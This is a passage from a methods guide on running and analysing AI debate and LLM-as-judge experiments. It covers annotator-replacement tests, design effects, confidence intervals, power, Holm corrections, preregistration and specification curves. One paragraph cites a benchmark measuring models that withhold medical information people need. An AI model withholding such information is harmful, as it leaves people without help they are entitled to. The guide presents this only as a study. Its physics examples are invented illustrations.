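A researcher may also want to know whether a model codes as well as another person would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that compares the model with each human coder in turn, using the remaining coders as the standard. The test needs at least three human coders and 50 to 100 items. Kappa between the model and a person doesn't settle the question, because there is no fixed value at which replacing a human coder with the model becomes acceptable.

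Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and a model all code the same 100 turns. The researcher sets Ana's codes aside and checks, turn by turn, whether the model or Ana agrees better with Ben and Carla. The model does at least as well as Ana on 88 turns, and Ana does at least as well as the model on 85, with ties counting for both. Because a model costs less than a person, the researcher also allows it a small handicap, chosen in advance, here 10 percentage points. The model beats Ana if its 88% is significantly higher than 75%, which is her 85% minus the handicap, as it is here. The researcher repeats the comparison for Ben and Carla, and adjusts for having run three tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people, here two of the three.

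That test works only if the same people code all the items, which is often impractical with online workers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The new test repeatedly draws a random set of items and, for each item, a few of its human codes. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, replaces one human code per item with the model's, and calculates alpha again. By default, the model may increase disagreement by no more than 10%. If alpha is 0.60 among people, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha with the model has to stay reliably above 0.56. About 100 items are often enough. The researchers advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is too little agreement for the model to preserve.

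One study tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 with whichever of five prompts worked best for each model. The outcome depended mainly on the dataset, so a model that passes on one codebook still needs testing on the next.

Neither test checks whether a model's errors are spread evenly across conditions, and Baumann and colleagues found that passing the original test did not guarantee correct conclusions. A researcher whose model passes still needs the human-coded sample from each condition.

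## Sampling questions and models, and computing uncertainty

A debate study tests particular questions, models, prompts and judges, but researchers usually draw broader conclusions from it. How far those conclusions can generalize depends on how many of each the researchers used and how they chose them. For example, 1,000 debates on 50 questions still provide a sample of only 50 questions from which to generalize to others.

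### What the results should generalise to

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, hypothetical set of similar questions. Accuracy on the sample estimates accuracy on the whole set, and the margin of error describes how far apart the two are likely to be. The same reasoning applies to topics, models, prompts and people. To estimate how much its result varies across topics, for example, a study must include several topics.

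| To generalise to other | One study's sample | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 976 programming problems | Elasky and colleagues |
| Topics | One, COVID-19 | Rahman and colleagues |
| Models | Five pairings of debater and judge | Elasky and colleagues |
| Prompts | Two judge prompts, tried with two pairings | Elasky and colleagues |
| People | 68 judges with firm views | Rahman and colleagues |

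The 976 problems allow a fairly precise claim about programming competitions, but only for the models tested.

A margin of error also covers only random sampling error. Test questions aren't a random sample of the questions that supervisors will one day face, and adding more questions from the same test doesn't make them more representative.

### How the choice of questions changes the result

Researchers often keep only the questions on which models disagree, because there is little to debate on the others. The results then apply only to disputed questions. In the GPT-4o study by Hao and colleagues, individual accuracy rose by 3.7 points on the 21% of questions where copies of the model disagreed. If the exchange leaves accuracy on the other questions unchanged, the gain over all questions is about 0.8 points.

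Selecting questions by a model's first answers can make debate appear to improve accuracy when it has no effect. Suppose a judge has an even chance of being right on each of 100 questions and gets 50 wrong. The researcher keeps those 50 as the hard ones and runs debates that have no effect. The judge will get about 25 of them right the second time, so accuracy appears to rise from 0% to 50%. To avoid this, the researcher should discard the answers used for selection and run direct answering again on the selected questions.

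Dropping failed runs is another kind of selection. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether a model judge's earlier verdicts in a conversation affect its next one. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on computer code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. The earlier verdicts made "no" about five percentage points more likely on average, which is a good reason to give a judge a new conversation for every debate. But the software could not extract a yes or no from 9.7% of answers in fresh conversations, compared with 6.3% to 7.4% of answers that followed earlier verdicts. Temkit left these answers out, then recalculated the effect with them included. It shrank from −0.17 standard deviations to −0.025 when they all counted against it, and grew to −0.32 when they all counted in its favour. Neither extreme is likely, but a failure rate of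 7% can matter when the effect is small.

The same method works for the eight physics debates in which the judge named no answer. Accuracy is 75% if all eight count as wrong and 81% if all eight count as right. Elasky and colleagues excluded fewer than 5% of questions for repeated failures and compared conditions only on questions with valid results in every condition. This prevents hard questions from dropping out of only one condition, but it also leaves out questions on which any condition tends to fail.

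A judge may have seen the test questions in its training data. Suppose it has memorised the answers to 60 of 100 questions and gets them right in every condition. On the other 40, debate raises its accuracy from 50% to 70%. The measured gain over all 100 questions is only 8 points, although the gain is 20 points on the questions it hasn't memorised. The judge's accuracy when answering directly shows how well it does without debate, but not whether it remembered the answers or worked them out. Newly written questions are safer because the judge is less likely to have seen them in training.

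The measured gain in accuracy also depends on how many judges start out with the right answer. Carro and colleagues recruited judges so that about half in each condition held a false belief about the topic, which makes the conditions easier to compare but doesn't represent the public. If 80% of people had started out right and changed their answers at the same rates as in the study, accuracy after debate would be 79%, so the 16-point gain would disappear. Consultancy scores similarly depend on how often the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer.

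### Why more debates on the same questions help so little

Verdicts on the same question tend to be alike, because some questions are easier to judge than others. A group of observations that resemble each other in this way is called a *cluster*. The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, measures how alike they are. It is 0 if knowing the question doesn't help to predict the verdict, and 1 if all debates on a question end the same way. The *design effect* shows how much information this costs:

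design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of debates per question. Dividing the total number of debates by the design effect gives the number of effective observations, which is the number of independent debates that would be equally informative.

Suppose the physics researcher runs 20 debates on each of 50 questions, and the ICC is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, so her 1,000 debates are worth about 149 independent ones. If the judge is right 60% of the time, the 95% margin of error for 1,000 independent debates would be 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 3.0 percentage points. With 149 in place of 1,000, it is 7.9 points. She could have spent the same 1,000 debates differently:

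| Questions | Debates on each | Design effect | Effective observations | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 6.7 | 149 | 7.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.7 | 270 | 5.8 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.2 | 455 | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.0 points |

Even an unlimited number of debates on the 50 questions would give only as much information as 167 independent debates (50 / 0.3), so the margin would never fall below 7.4 points. But if she only wanted to know the judge's accuracy on those 50 questions, the margin would be 2.5 points, because the choice of questions would no longer add error.

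An ICC of 0.3 is not extreme. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, which gives an ICC of one third. Collecting two answers per question instead of one then reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Six answers reduce it by five-ninths, and the reduction can never exceed two-thirds, however many answers are collected.

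Lowering the temperature to make the verdicts more consistent doesn't help. At temperature 0, a judge may always be right on a question it previously got right 60% of the time, and always wrong on a question it got right 40% of the time. The repeated verdicts on each question then all agree, so they provide only one observation, and the judge's average accuracy may also have changed.

Standard errors can be much too small if they ignore clusters of related questions. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. On another reading test, with only three or four questions per passage, the increase was 10%.

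A small ICC can also greatly reduce the effective sample size if the clusters are large. Temkit's main analysis has 8,387 observations from 63 items, or about 133 per item. The ICC for items was 0.066, which gives a design effect of 9.7, and Temkit estimates that it has about 870 effective observations. That calculation leaves out the similarity between verdicts from the same model. Each of the 12 models contributed about 700 observations, and the ICC for models was 0.026. If the result is meant to apply to other models as well as other items, the effective number falls to about 300.

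### When the questions share a source

Different questions can also resemble each other. Reading tests usually have several questions about each story, and Carro and colleagues' 100 subtopics cover only ten topics. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much this matters with GSM-Symbolic, a test made by turning school mathematics questions into templates and filling them with different names and numbers. A small model answered the problems, and Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from.

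| Templates | Problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contain the true score | Same, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

In sets of 100 problems, scores varied more than three times as much when the problems came from ten templates as when they came from 100. Differences between templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in success. Rewriting old questions with new numbers may help against memorisation, but it therefore adds few independent questions.

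The last column shows a limit of resampling whole templates, the usual remedy. It works well with many templates, but ten are too few to show how much templates differ. The problem was worse with SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks from 12 programming projects. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from two projects, intervals based on resampling projects contained the true score 53% of the time. With one project they never did, because there were no other projects to draw in the resampling.

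Qiu proposes estimating the ICC from other data, such as a pilot study or the published results of earlier systems, and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With ten problems per template and an ICC of 0.74, the interval becomes 2.8 times as wide. On the sets drawn from few sources, between 93% and 98% of the widened intervals contained the true score. A pilot needs at least 15 sources to be reliable, and an ICC measured with one model may be wrong for another. Across 129 systems tested on SWE-bench, most ICCs were between 0.007 and 0.073.

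This casts some doubt on an interval reported by Carro and colleagues. After reading a debate, 58% of people correctly answered a question about a different subtopic, with an interval from 49% to 67% based on resampling topics. Treating the 89 people as independent gives a slightly wider interval, from 48% to 69%. Topics may have made little difference, but with only ten of them, the interval from resampling may also be too narrow.

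### Comparing two conditions on the same questions

If debate and direct answering use the same questions, the researcher should compare the results question by question. In the physics study, the judge was right on 96 of 128 questions after debate and on 88 in direct answering. Suppose it was right both times on 76 questions, only after debate on 20, only in direct answering on 12, and neither time on the other 20. Treating the two conditions as unrelated samples gives debate's lead of 6.25 percentage points a 95% interval from −4.7 to 17.2. The *paired* interval is narrower, from −2.3 to 14.8, because questions that are easy or hard in both conditions no longer add to the uncertainty.

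The researcher can also apply *McNemar's test* to the 32 questions on which the conditions differ. Carro and colleagues used this test on changed answers. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would occur about 22% of the time by chance. The test assumes one pair of verdicts per question, so a researcher who runs 20 debates on each question can't treat them as 20 separate pairs.

The *bootstrap* can handle repeated debates. The researcher draws 50 questions at random from her 50, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a question is drawn, all of its debates in both conditions are included. She calculates debate's lead in this new sample, repeats the procedure 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as her interval. Elasky and colleagues did this with macro-F1, because there is no simple formula for its uncertainty. The Qwen3.5-122B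 and Gemini pairings both gained 14.0 points, but the interval ran from 10.5 to 17.8 with 976 programming problems and from 6.1 to 22.7 with 120 puzzles.

A *mixed-effects model* is more useful when verdicts belong to several kinds of cluster at once. In the COVID-19 study, 68 people judged 896 sessions about 121 claims, so resampling only people or only claims would ignore the clustering in the other. A mixed-effects model estimates the effect of debate together with how much accuracy varies between people and between claims. It should also let the benefit of debate vary, since debate may help with one claim and not with another. A model that assumes a constant benefit will usually give too small a margin of error. With only a few people or claims, though, the software can't estimate this variation reliably.

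### The dispute over intervals in small studies

The margins of error above use the normal approximation, which assumes that a sample's accuracy follows a bell curve around the true value. The central limit theorem (CLT) guarantees this for large samples. Miller recommends the approximation for most tests and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling or the score is complicated.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many tests are too small for the normal approximation. If a judge is right in all 20 debates, the approximation gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty. The *Wilson interval* includes every true accuracy that is reasonably compatible with the result, which here means 84% to 100%. In simulations with 100 questions, where the true accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, Bowyer and colleagues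 found that 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. Wilson intervals did well, as did Bayesian intervals, which start by treating all accuracies as equally likely and update on the data.

The simulations favoured the Bayesian method somewhat, because they drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found that the Bayesian method generally did no worse than the normal approximation.

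*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports further simulations, with 15 to 100 questions, to choose the default methods for the software package evalstats. The simulations confirmed that the Wilson interval works well for a single accuracy, and Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 questions. For paired right-or-wrong verdicts, the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one imaginary question that only the first condition gets right and one that only the second gets right, performed better than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. When debates are repeated, the researcher can average the verdicts on each question and analyse the averages with an interval designed for scores between 0 and 1. The software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions.

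Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than it seems, because they accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands of questions and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. For a typical debate study, the choice of interval makes little difference unless accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. With 96 correct verdicts out of 128, the normal interval runs from 67.5% to 82.5% and the Wilson interval from 66.8% to 81.7%. In the paired comparison, the normal interval runs from −2.3 to 14.8 points and the Bonett-Price interval from −2.6 to 14.9. Ignoring clustering with a design effect of 6.7 makes an interval 2.6 times too narrow, so a researcher with limited time would do better to account for clustering first.

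Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 scores are too narrow in small samples. This warning applies to the puzzle results of Elasky and colleagues, which come from only 120 puzzles. The gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points are large enough, though, that somewhat wider intervals would probably still exclude zero.

### How many questions are enough

*Power* is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant effect if there is a real one of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a paired comparison, the number of questions required is approximately

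n = 7.85 × V / d²

where V is the variance of the difference between conditions from question to question, d is the smallest effect worth detecting, and 7.85 is the constant for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level.

In the physics study, V is about 0.246, based on the 32 questions on which the conditions differed. To detect a true gain of 6.25 points, the researcher needs 7.85 × 0.246 / 0.0625², or about 495 questions. With 128 questions, her power is about 30%. A significant result would probably exaggerate the benefit, because the observed gain must be about 8.6 points or more to be significant.

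Repeating debates raises power less than adding questions does. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. Collecting the same 1,980 answers from 1,980 different questions would lower the detectable difference to 4.2 points.

Carro and colleagues calculated before their study that they needed at least 200 participants to detect a "medium" effect. In a comparison of accuracy between two equal groups, that means a difference of about 25 percentage points, which is more than most debate studies have found. Their final sample had 92 debate judges and 80 consultancy judges, so a comparison of final accuracy has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 21 points. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 390 people in each group. The lack of a significant difference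 between these two groups is therefore weak evidence that debate and consultancy work equally well.

This kind of calculation can also help interpret a null result. Elasky and colleagues multiplied the standard error of the difference by 2.8 (the square root of 7.85) to get their limit of 3 to 5 points for the two pairings that gained nothing. The intervals around the actual results are more informative. They run from −0.9 to 3.7 points for the gpt-oss pairing and from −3.4 to 3.1 for the smaller Qwen pairing, so debate may have helped a little or done some harm.

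### Correcting for many tests

A researcher who runs ten independent tests of effects that don't exist has a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The *Holm correction* keeps this chance at 5% for the whole set. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If the p-value is below that threshold, it compares the next with 0.05 divided by the number of tests remaining, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold. That test and all those after it count as not significant.

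The five main comparisons by Elasky and colleagues show how this works.

| Pairing | p-value | Threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, programming | below 0.001 | 0.05 / 5 = 0.010 | Yes |
| Gemini, puzzles | below 0.001 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| Claude Opus, puzzles | 0.003 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.017 | Yes |
| gpt-oss, programming | 0.234 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 | No |
| Qwen3.5-35B, programming | 0.930 | not tested | No |

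Whether a result remains significant after correction depends on which tests are corrected together. Elasky and colleagues divide the paper's comparisons, about 30 in all, into families and do not correct across them. If all 30 were treated as one family, the Claude result might not remain significant. Treating the five main comparisons as a family is reasonable because they answer the paper's central question, but the choice is more convincing if researchers make it before seeing the results. Leaving out comparisons that researchers ran but did not report would defeat the purpose of the correction.

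Ranking models involves comparing every pair, so the significance tests need a correction for multiple comparisons. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine models on a benchmark with 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not pair the models' answers by question. Pairing them might have made some of these gaps significant. Most debate studies have far fewer questions, so a ranking of nine debaters whose scores differ by a point or two would mean very little.

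Correcting for multiple comparisons can't make up for an interval method that performs poorly on small samples. Arawjo compared eight prompts, which form 28 pairs, on random sets of 20 support tickets. Even after correction, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals missed the true difference in about 90% of the sets. With Bonett-Price intervals, this happened in only 0.6% of the sets, but the intervals were so conservative that they ruled out the worst prompt in just 3%. With 80 tickets, they ruled it out in 97%.

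### What to do with only a handful of models

Most debate studies test only a few models, and more questions can't make up for this. Suppose a researcher tests five pairings of models and debate does better in all of them. If debate were equally likely to do better or worse in each pairing, all five results would still go the same way about 6% of the time. Five pairings therefore can't show at the usual 5% level that debate tends to help across models, however clear the result is within each one.

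The same limit applies to explanations of why debate helps some pairings. Elasky and colleagues propose that the critic needs a usable advantage, and this rule fits all five of their pairings. But there are ten ways to pick three pairings out of five, so a rule that picked three at random would have a one in ten chance of picking the three that gained from debate. The pairings are also not fully independent, because Qwen3.5-35B was the judge in one and the debater in another.

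When a study tests only a few models, it is better to treat each pairing as a case study, reporting an effect and an interval for each and limiting the conclusion to the models tested. An average over the pairings can be misleading because it depends on which models were included. If debate gains 14 points in three pairings and nothing in two, the average gain is 8.4 points, although no pairing had a gain of that size.

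Claims about groups of models need several models from each group. Temkit found the same effect in the models of every provider but made no claims about providers, because it tested only one to four models from each. Five versions of one model may share weaknesses, so models from different developers are a better test of whether a result is general. The strongest test of a proposed rule is to use it to predict the result for a new pairing before running the debates.

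## Preregistering an experiment with language models

Predicting the result for a new pairing of models is a strong test only if readers can check that the prediction came first. Researchers can make this possible through *preregistration*, which means posting their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses, before collecting data, on a public website that records the date and keeps the original text. Analyses in the plan are *confirmatory*, while those that researchers choose after seeing the data are *exploratory*, and their results need a further study to confirm them.

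Psychologists took up preregistration after many published results failed to replicate. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes a 2015 replication project in which 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies in psychology tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Preregistration could produce this pattern by limiting how much researchers tune their studies to get significant results, but more careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister. Vaccaro argues that experiments with language models need preregistration even more, because they are so cheap to repeat.

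### Why cheap experiments are easy to tune

In the physics study, each question needs eight model calls: six for the speeches in a three-round debate, one for the verdict, and one for direct answering. At one cent per call, all 128 questions cost about $10. If the researcher changes only the judge's prompt and reuses the old transcripts, another attempt costs less than $3.

If debate makes no difference, each version of the prompt a researcher tries is another chance of a false positive, like an extra significance test. Versions that share questions and transcripts tend to succeed or fail together, so each adds less risk than an independent test would. The researcher may not notice that she is searching for a prompt that gives the result she expects, because it's natural to look for flaws in a prompt after a disappointing result and to stop once she gets the expected one.

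Studies with human participants also leave many choices open, but each new attempt takes time and wages. Standard benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed. Experiments with models are cheap to rerun and leave many choices open. Vaccaro lists 31 choices that researchers can tune, in seven groups. The table gives an example from each group for a debate study.

| Group | How a researcher could tune a debate study |
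|---|---|
| Choice of model | Trying several judges and keeping the one that gains most from debate |
| Setup around the model | Letting the judge remember earlier debates if that helps |
| Prompts | Polishing the debaters' instructions but not the consultant's |
| Design | Dropping questions on which debate did badly |
| Processing of replies | Retrying unclear verdicts after debates but not in direct answering |
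| Analysis | Switching from accuracy to macro-F1 |
| Reporting | Leaving out the pairings that gained nothing |

Most of these choices don't appear in the published paper. If a paper reports results for one judge, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried five.

### One question, 2,430 experiments

Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much such choices can matter. It tested whether models show *anchoring*, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number seen just before (the anchor). Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Each version produced an anchoring index, which is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if estimates move towards it. For people, the index is typically between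 0.3 and 0.6.

The results ranged from below zero, meaning that the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could choose versions showing that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they do the opposite. The researcher could even pick three models from three companies that agree and present this as a check that the finding is general, and readers wouldn't see the many versions that contradicted it.

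Some of the spread probably reflects real differences, since one model may be more prone to anchoring than another, and some is probably chance. Vaccaro offers the simulation only as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models anchor. The simulation shows that a few defensible choices can determine the result, but not how often researchers exploit them.

### A sample preregistration

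A preregistration that follows Vaccaro's template includes exact model versions, complete prompts, settings, rules for handling unusable replies, and an account of the pilot work. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, recommends that a preregistration describe the main analyses exactly and be short and easy to read. Researchers can follow both sets of advice by keeping the plan short and attaching the prompts and codebook as files.

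The physics researcher could treat her 128 questions as a pilot and register a larger study. (The plan and its numbers are invented.)

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data so far | None on the 500 test questions. The pilot used 128 other questions. |
| Hypothesis | The judge answers more questions correctly after a debate than in direct answering. |
| Primary indicator | Gain = (questions right after debate − questions right in direct answering) / 500 |
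| Models | Debaters: Qwen3.5-122B, temperature 0.7. Judge: Qwen3.5-35B, temperature 0. The digital fingerprint of each model's files is attached. |
| Prompts | All attached word for word. The judge's prompt after a debate is: "Two speakers have each defended one answer. Decide which answer is correct. End with ANSWER 1 or ANSWER 2." For direct answering, the first sentence is missing. |
| Format | Three simultaneous rounds, at most 150 words per turn. A script assigns the answers and their order at random. |
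| Questions and runs | 500 questions, with one debate and one direct answer for each. |
| Stopping rule | Stop when all 500 questions have run in both conditions. No significance tests before then. |
| Refusals and unclear verdicts | One retry with the same settings, then the verdict counts as wrong. If a debater refuses to defend its answer, the judge still reads the transcript. |
| Codebook | Attached. A turn contains a concession if the debater accepts a point that weakens its own answer. A named model codes all 3,000 turns, and two people code a random 200 to correct its estimate. |
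| Analysis | Bonett-Price 95% interval for the gain, paired by question. The data support the hypothesis if the whole interval is above zero. |
| Pilot history | Six judge prompts, two temperatures and two judges. The chosen version had the largest gain, 6.25 points. |
| Exploratory analyses | Whether the gain differs between areas of physics, and whether debates with concessions end in correct verdicts more often. |

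The formula always divides by 500, so the researcher can't raise debate's score by dropping debates without a verdict, as she could have in the pilot. The plan also applies the same retry rule in both conditions.

Without a stopping rule, the researcher could test the results after every 100 questions and stop as soon as they were significant. With five such tests, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. She could still plan early tests, but would have to use a stricter threshold for each.

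Readers can use the pilot history to judge how much to trust the expected gain. The best of several pilot results is usually partly luck, so the true gain is probably smaller than 6.25 points. With 500 questions, the study has 80% power to detect a 6.25-point gain but only about 44% power to detect a 4-point gain, so the researcher may want more questions.

The plan has to include the complete prompts because small changes to a prompt can alter a model's answers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites a study in which models' moral judgments shifted when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". Lin also asks researchers to record the date of their queries, because a company can update a model without announcing it. The fingerprint in the plan avoids this problem, but it is available only for models whose files are public.

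A persuasion study needs to define its primary outcome carefully, because the model may argue in either direction. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested whether warnings protect people from political persuasion by AI. In its second experiment, the registered outcome was the change in belief in the direction the model argued for. If the model tries to lower a belief and a participant moves from 60 to 40, the researchers subtract both ratings from 100, which gives 40 and 60, and record a change of +20. The plan also lists every variable in the statistical model, including the belief before the conversation, so that researchers don't add or remove any after seeing the results.

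### Comparing published papers with their plans

A preregistered plan helps readers only if they can compare it with the paper. Hackenburg and colleagues registered each of their four persuasion studies and the selection tournament that preceded the first, and they list departures from the plans in an appendix. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) marks each analysis as preregistered or exploratory. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which 369 people judged debates, and describes departures from the plan in an appendix.

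*IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models withhold medical information that people need, prints each registered analysis beside the one the researchers ran. The plan was to leave out empty replies and average the harm scores for each scenario. The researchers instead analysed individual replies and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones a harm score of 4. Under the registered rules, five of the six models exceeded the threshold for harm, but GPT-5.2 did not reach significance (p = 0.08). The new rule for empty replies is defensible, because an empty reply to a medical question may well be harmful. Without the comparison, readers would not know that the result for GPT-5.2 depended on this rule. The researchers also added a system prompt, "You are a helpful AI assistant", although the plan had specified none.

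*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) includes a table of all the registered hypotheses and their results. In one analysis, the researchers replaced the registered McNemar test with a regression, then reported that McNemar's test led to the same conclusion. Running both analyses is the simplest way to show that a change like this didn't affect the conclusion.

The same table shows why a hypothesis needs a precise decision rule. One prediction was that people in one condition would choose sponsored products at least as often as people in another. The difference was 4.4 percentage points in the predicted direction, with an adjusted p-value of 0.59, and the table lists the prediction as supported, with a footnote. A non-significant difference is weak support for "at least as often", because the true difference could still lie in the other direction. Researchers could instead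 specify the largest acceptable shortfall in advance, such as 3 points, and count the prediction as supported only if the confidence interval excludes any larger shortfall.

Researchers also have to decide what to call a study with no registered plan of its own. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies, three of them preregistered. The remaining study repeated a registered one, except that the researchers told the model to be truthful. They decided on this change before collecting the data but still label the whole study exploratory. This is strict, but without a time-stamped plan readers could not verify that the decision came first.

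### Staged designs

Sometimes a researcher can't settle every detail before seeing some data. For example, they may not know whether the judge already answers nearly every physics question correctly, which would leave debate almost no room to help. In a *staged design*, the researcher registers a first step together with rules for what to do next. In one of Vaccaro's examples, if pilot accuracy is below 20%, the researcher makes the task easier by giving the model 500 more tokens of context. If accuracy is above 90%, they switch to harder questions from a backup set.

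The physics researcher could first run direct answering on 50 questions and use the harder set if the judge gets more than 45 right. Because the rule depends only on direct answering, she can't use it to pick the set on which debate does better. She should exclude those 50 questions from the main test. She should also register the harder set in advance, since otherwise she could write its questions with the judge's mistakes in mind.

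In a *registered report*, a journal's reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data. If the reviewers approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. This removes much of the incentive to tune the experiment, and reviewers can point out a design flaw while there is still time to fix it.

### Specification curves

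A registered plan fixes one *specification*, meaning one combination of model, prompt, settings, exclusion rules and analysis. Readers may reasonably ask whether another specification would have given a different result. A *specification curve* shows the results of many specifications. The researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination and sorts the results from smallest to largest. The plot shows each result as a point, with marks below it for the options that produced it, so readers can see which choices affect the result.

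The Qwen3.5-122B comparison by Elasky and colleagues used two judges and two prompts, which makes it a very small specification curve. Debate did better than consultancy in all four versions, but the gain ranged from 1.9 to 14.0 points. A paper that reported only the largest gain would have had the right direction but given a poor idea of the size.

*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) applied this method to a published software study and counted how many of the original conclusions each specification reproduced. Few gave a similar overall outcome. The marks showed that the results depended strongly on how the analyst modelled time, and that one technical setting made little difference. A curve can also support a published finding. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents repeatedly reran a published analysis, filling in details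 the original paper left open, and their estimates clustered around the original one.

Suppose the physics researcher registers two judges, three prompts, two temperatures and two rules for unclear verdicts, which gives 24 specifications. Debate does better in 20 of them, and significantly so in nine. The nine results are not independent, because all 24 specifications use the same questions and many share transcripts. To test whether nine is more than chance would produce, she can flip a coin for each question and, on heads, swap its debate and direct-answering results in every specification. She then recalculates the curve, and repeats this 1,000 times. If 20 of the shuffled curves have nine or more significant gains for debate, chance would produce such a result about 2% of the time.

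A researcher still has to choose the options, and can pad the curve with specifications that favour the preferred conclusion. One precaution is to fix the list of specifications before seeing any results. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), AI agents reanalysed 324 finance papers under this rule. An agent settled the full grid of specifications before any agent estimated an alternative specification, and the agents that prepared the data were not allowed to test for the effect. No agent could read published criticism of the paper it was analysing.

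*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) instead draws its specifications from AI agents with opposing views. The researchers prompted some agents to favour a hypothesis about immigration and welfare, some to oppose it and some to have no view, then logged every analysis the agents tried. After a methodological review, 4,392 specifications remained. Including opposing views makes it harder for one side to leave out the other's preferred analyses. The analyses still aren't all equally good, so the hypothesis can't be judged by counting how many specifications gave positive or negative estimates.

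### Objections to preregistration

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Vaccaro, Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) questions the value of preregistering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, saying "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". High costs make it difficult to try many versions of an experiment with human participants, so a registered plan gives some evidence of what the researchers did. With models, anyone can rerun the experiment and try other versions.

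Horton and colleagues had language models judge a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. Models playing right-wing characters generally judged the increase fairer than those playing left-wing ones. They repeated the test in ten languages, with ten rewordings, and with ten scenarios that a model had written to break the pattern. The general pattern held, although in the translated versions moderates and conservatives gave almost the same ratings. Readers learn more from these checks than they would from a registered plan for a single wording.

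Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because it removes the main obstacle to searching for a result. Researchers already register systematic reviews for a similar reason, even though anyone can repeat the analysis. The disagreement is partly about what the experiments are for. Horton and colleagues treat simulations as a way to develop ideas about people, which researchers must then confirm with human data. In a study of model debates, the models' behaviour is often the finding, so researchers can't rely on a later human experiment to expose a result obtained by tuning the study.

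A researcher could also tune first and register afterwards. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking" and argues that even a perfect plan can't prevent it. Vaccaro's template asks for the pilot history and a statement that data collection has not begun. A dishonest researcher can lie about both, but the lie would be on record. Testing on new questions offers some protection even against someone who lies. If a prompt worked only by luck on the pilot's 128 questions, it will probably fail on 500 others. New questions don't help if the prompt exploits a lasting quirk of the judge, because the quirk will affect them too.

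Another worry is that a fixed plan discourages unexpected discoveries. In *AsPredicted*, the blog post that introduced the registration site of that name, Uri, Joe and Leif (2015) reply that a plan restricts reviewers rather than researchers. If an unusual exclusion rule is in the plan, a reviewer has no reason to suspect that the researcher invented it after seeing the results. Researchers can still run other analyses if they label them exploratory.

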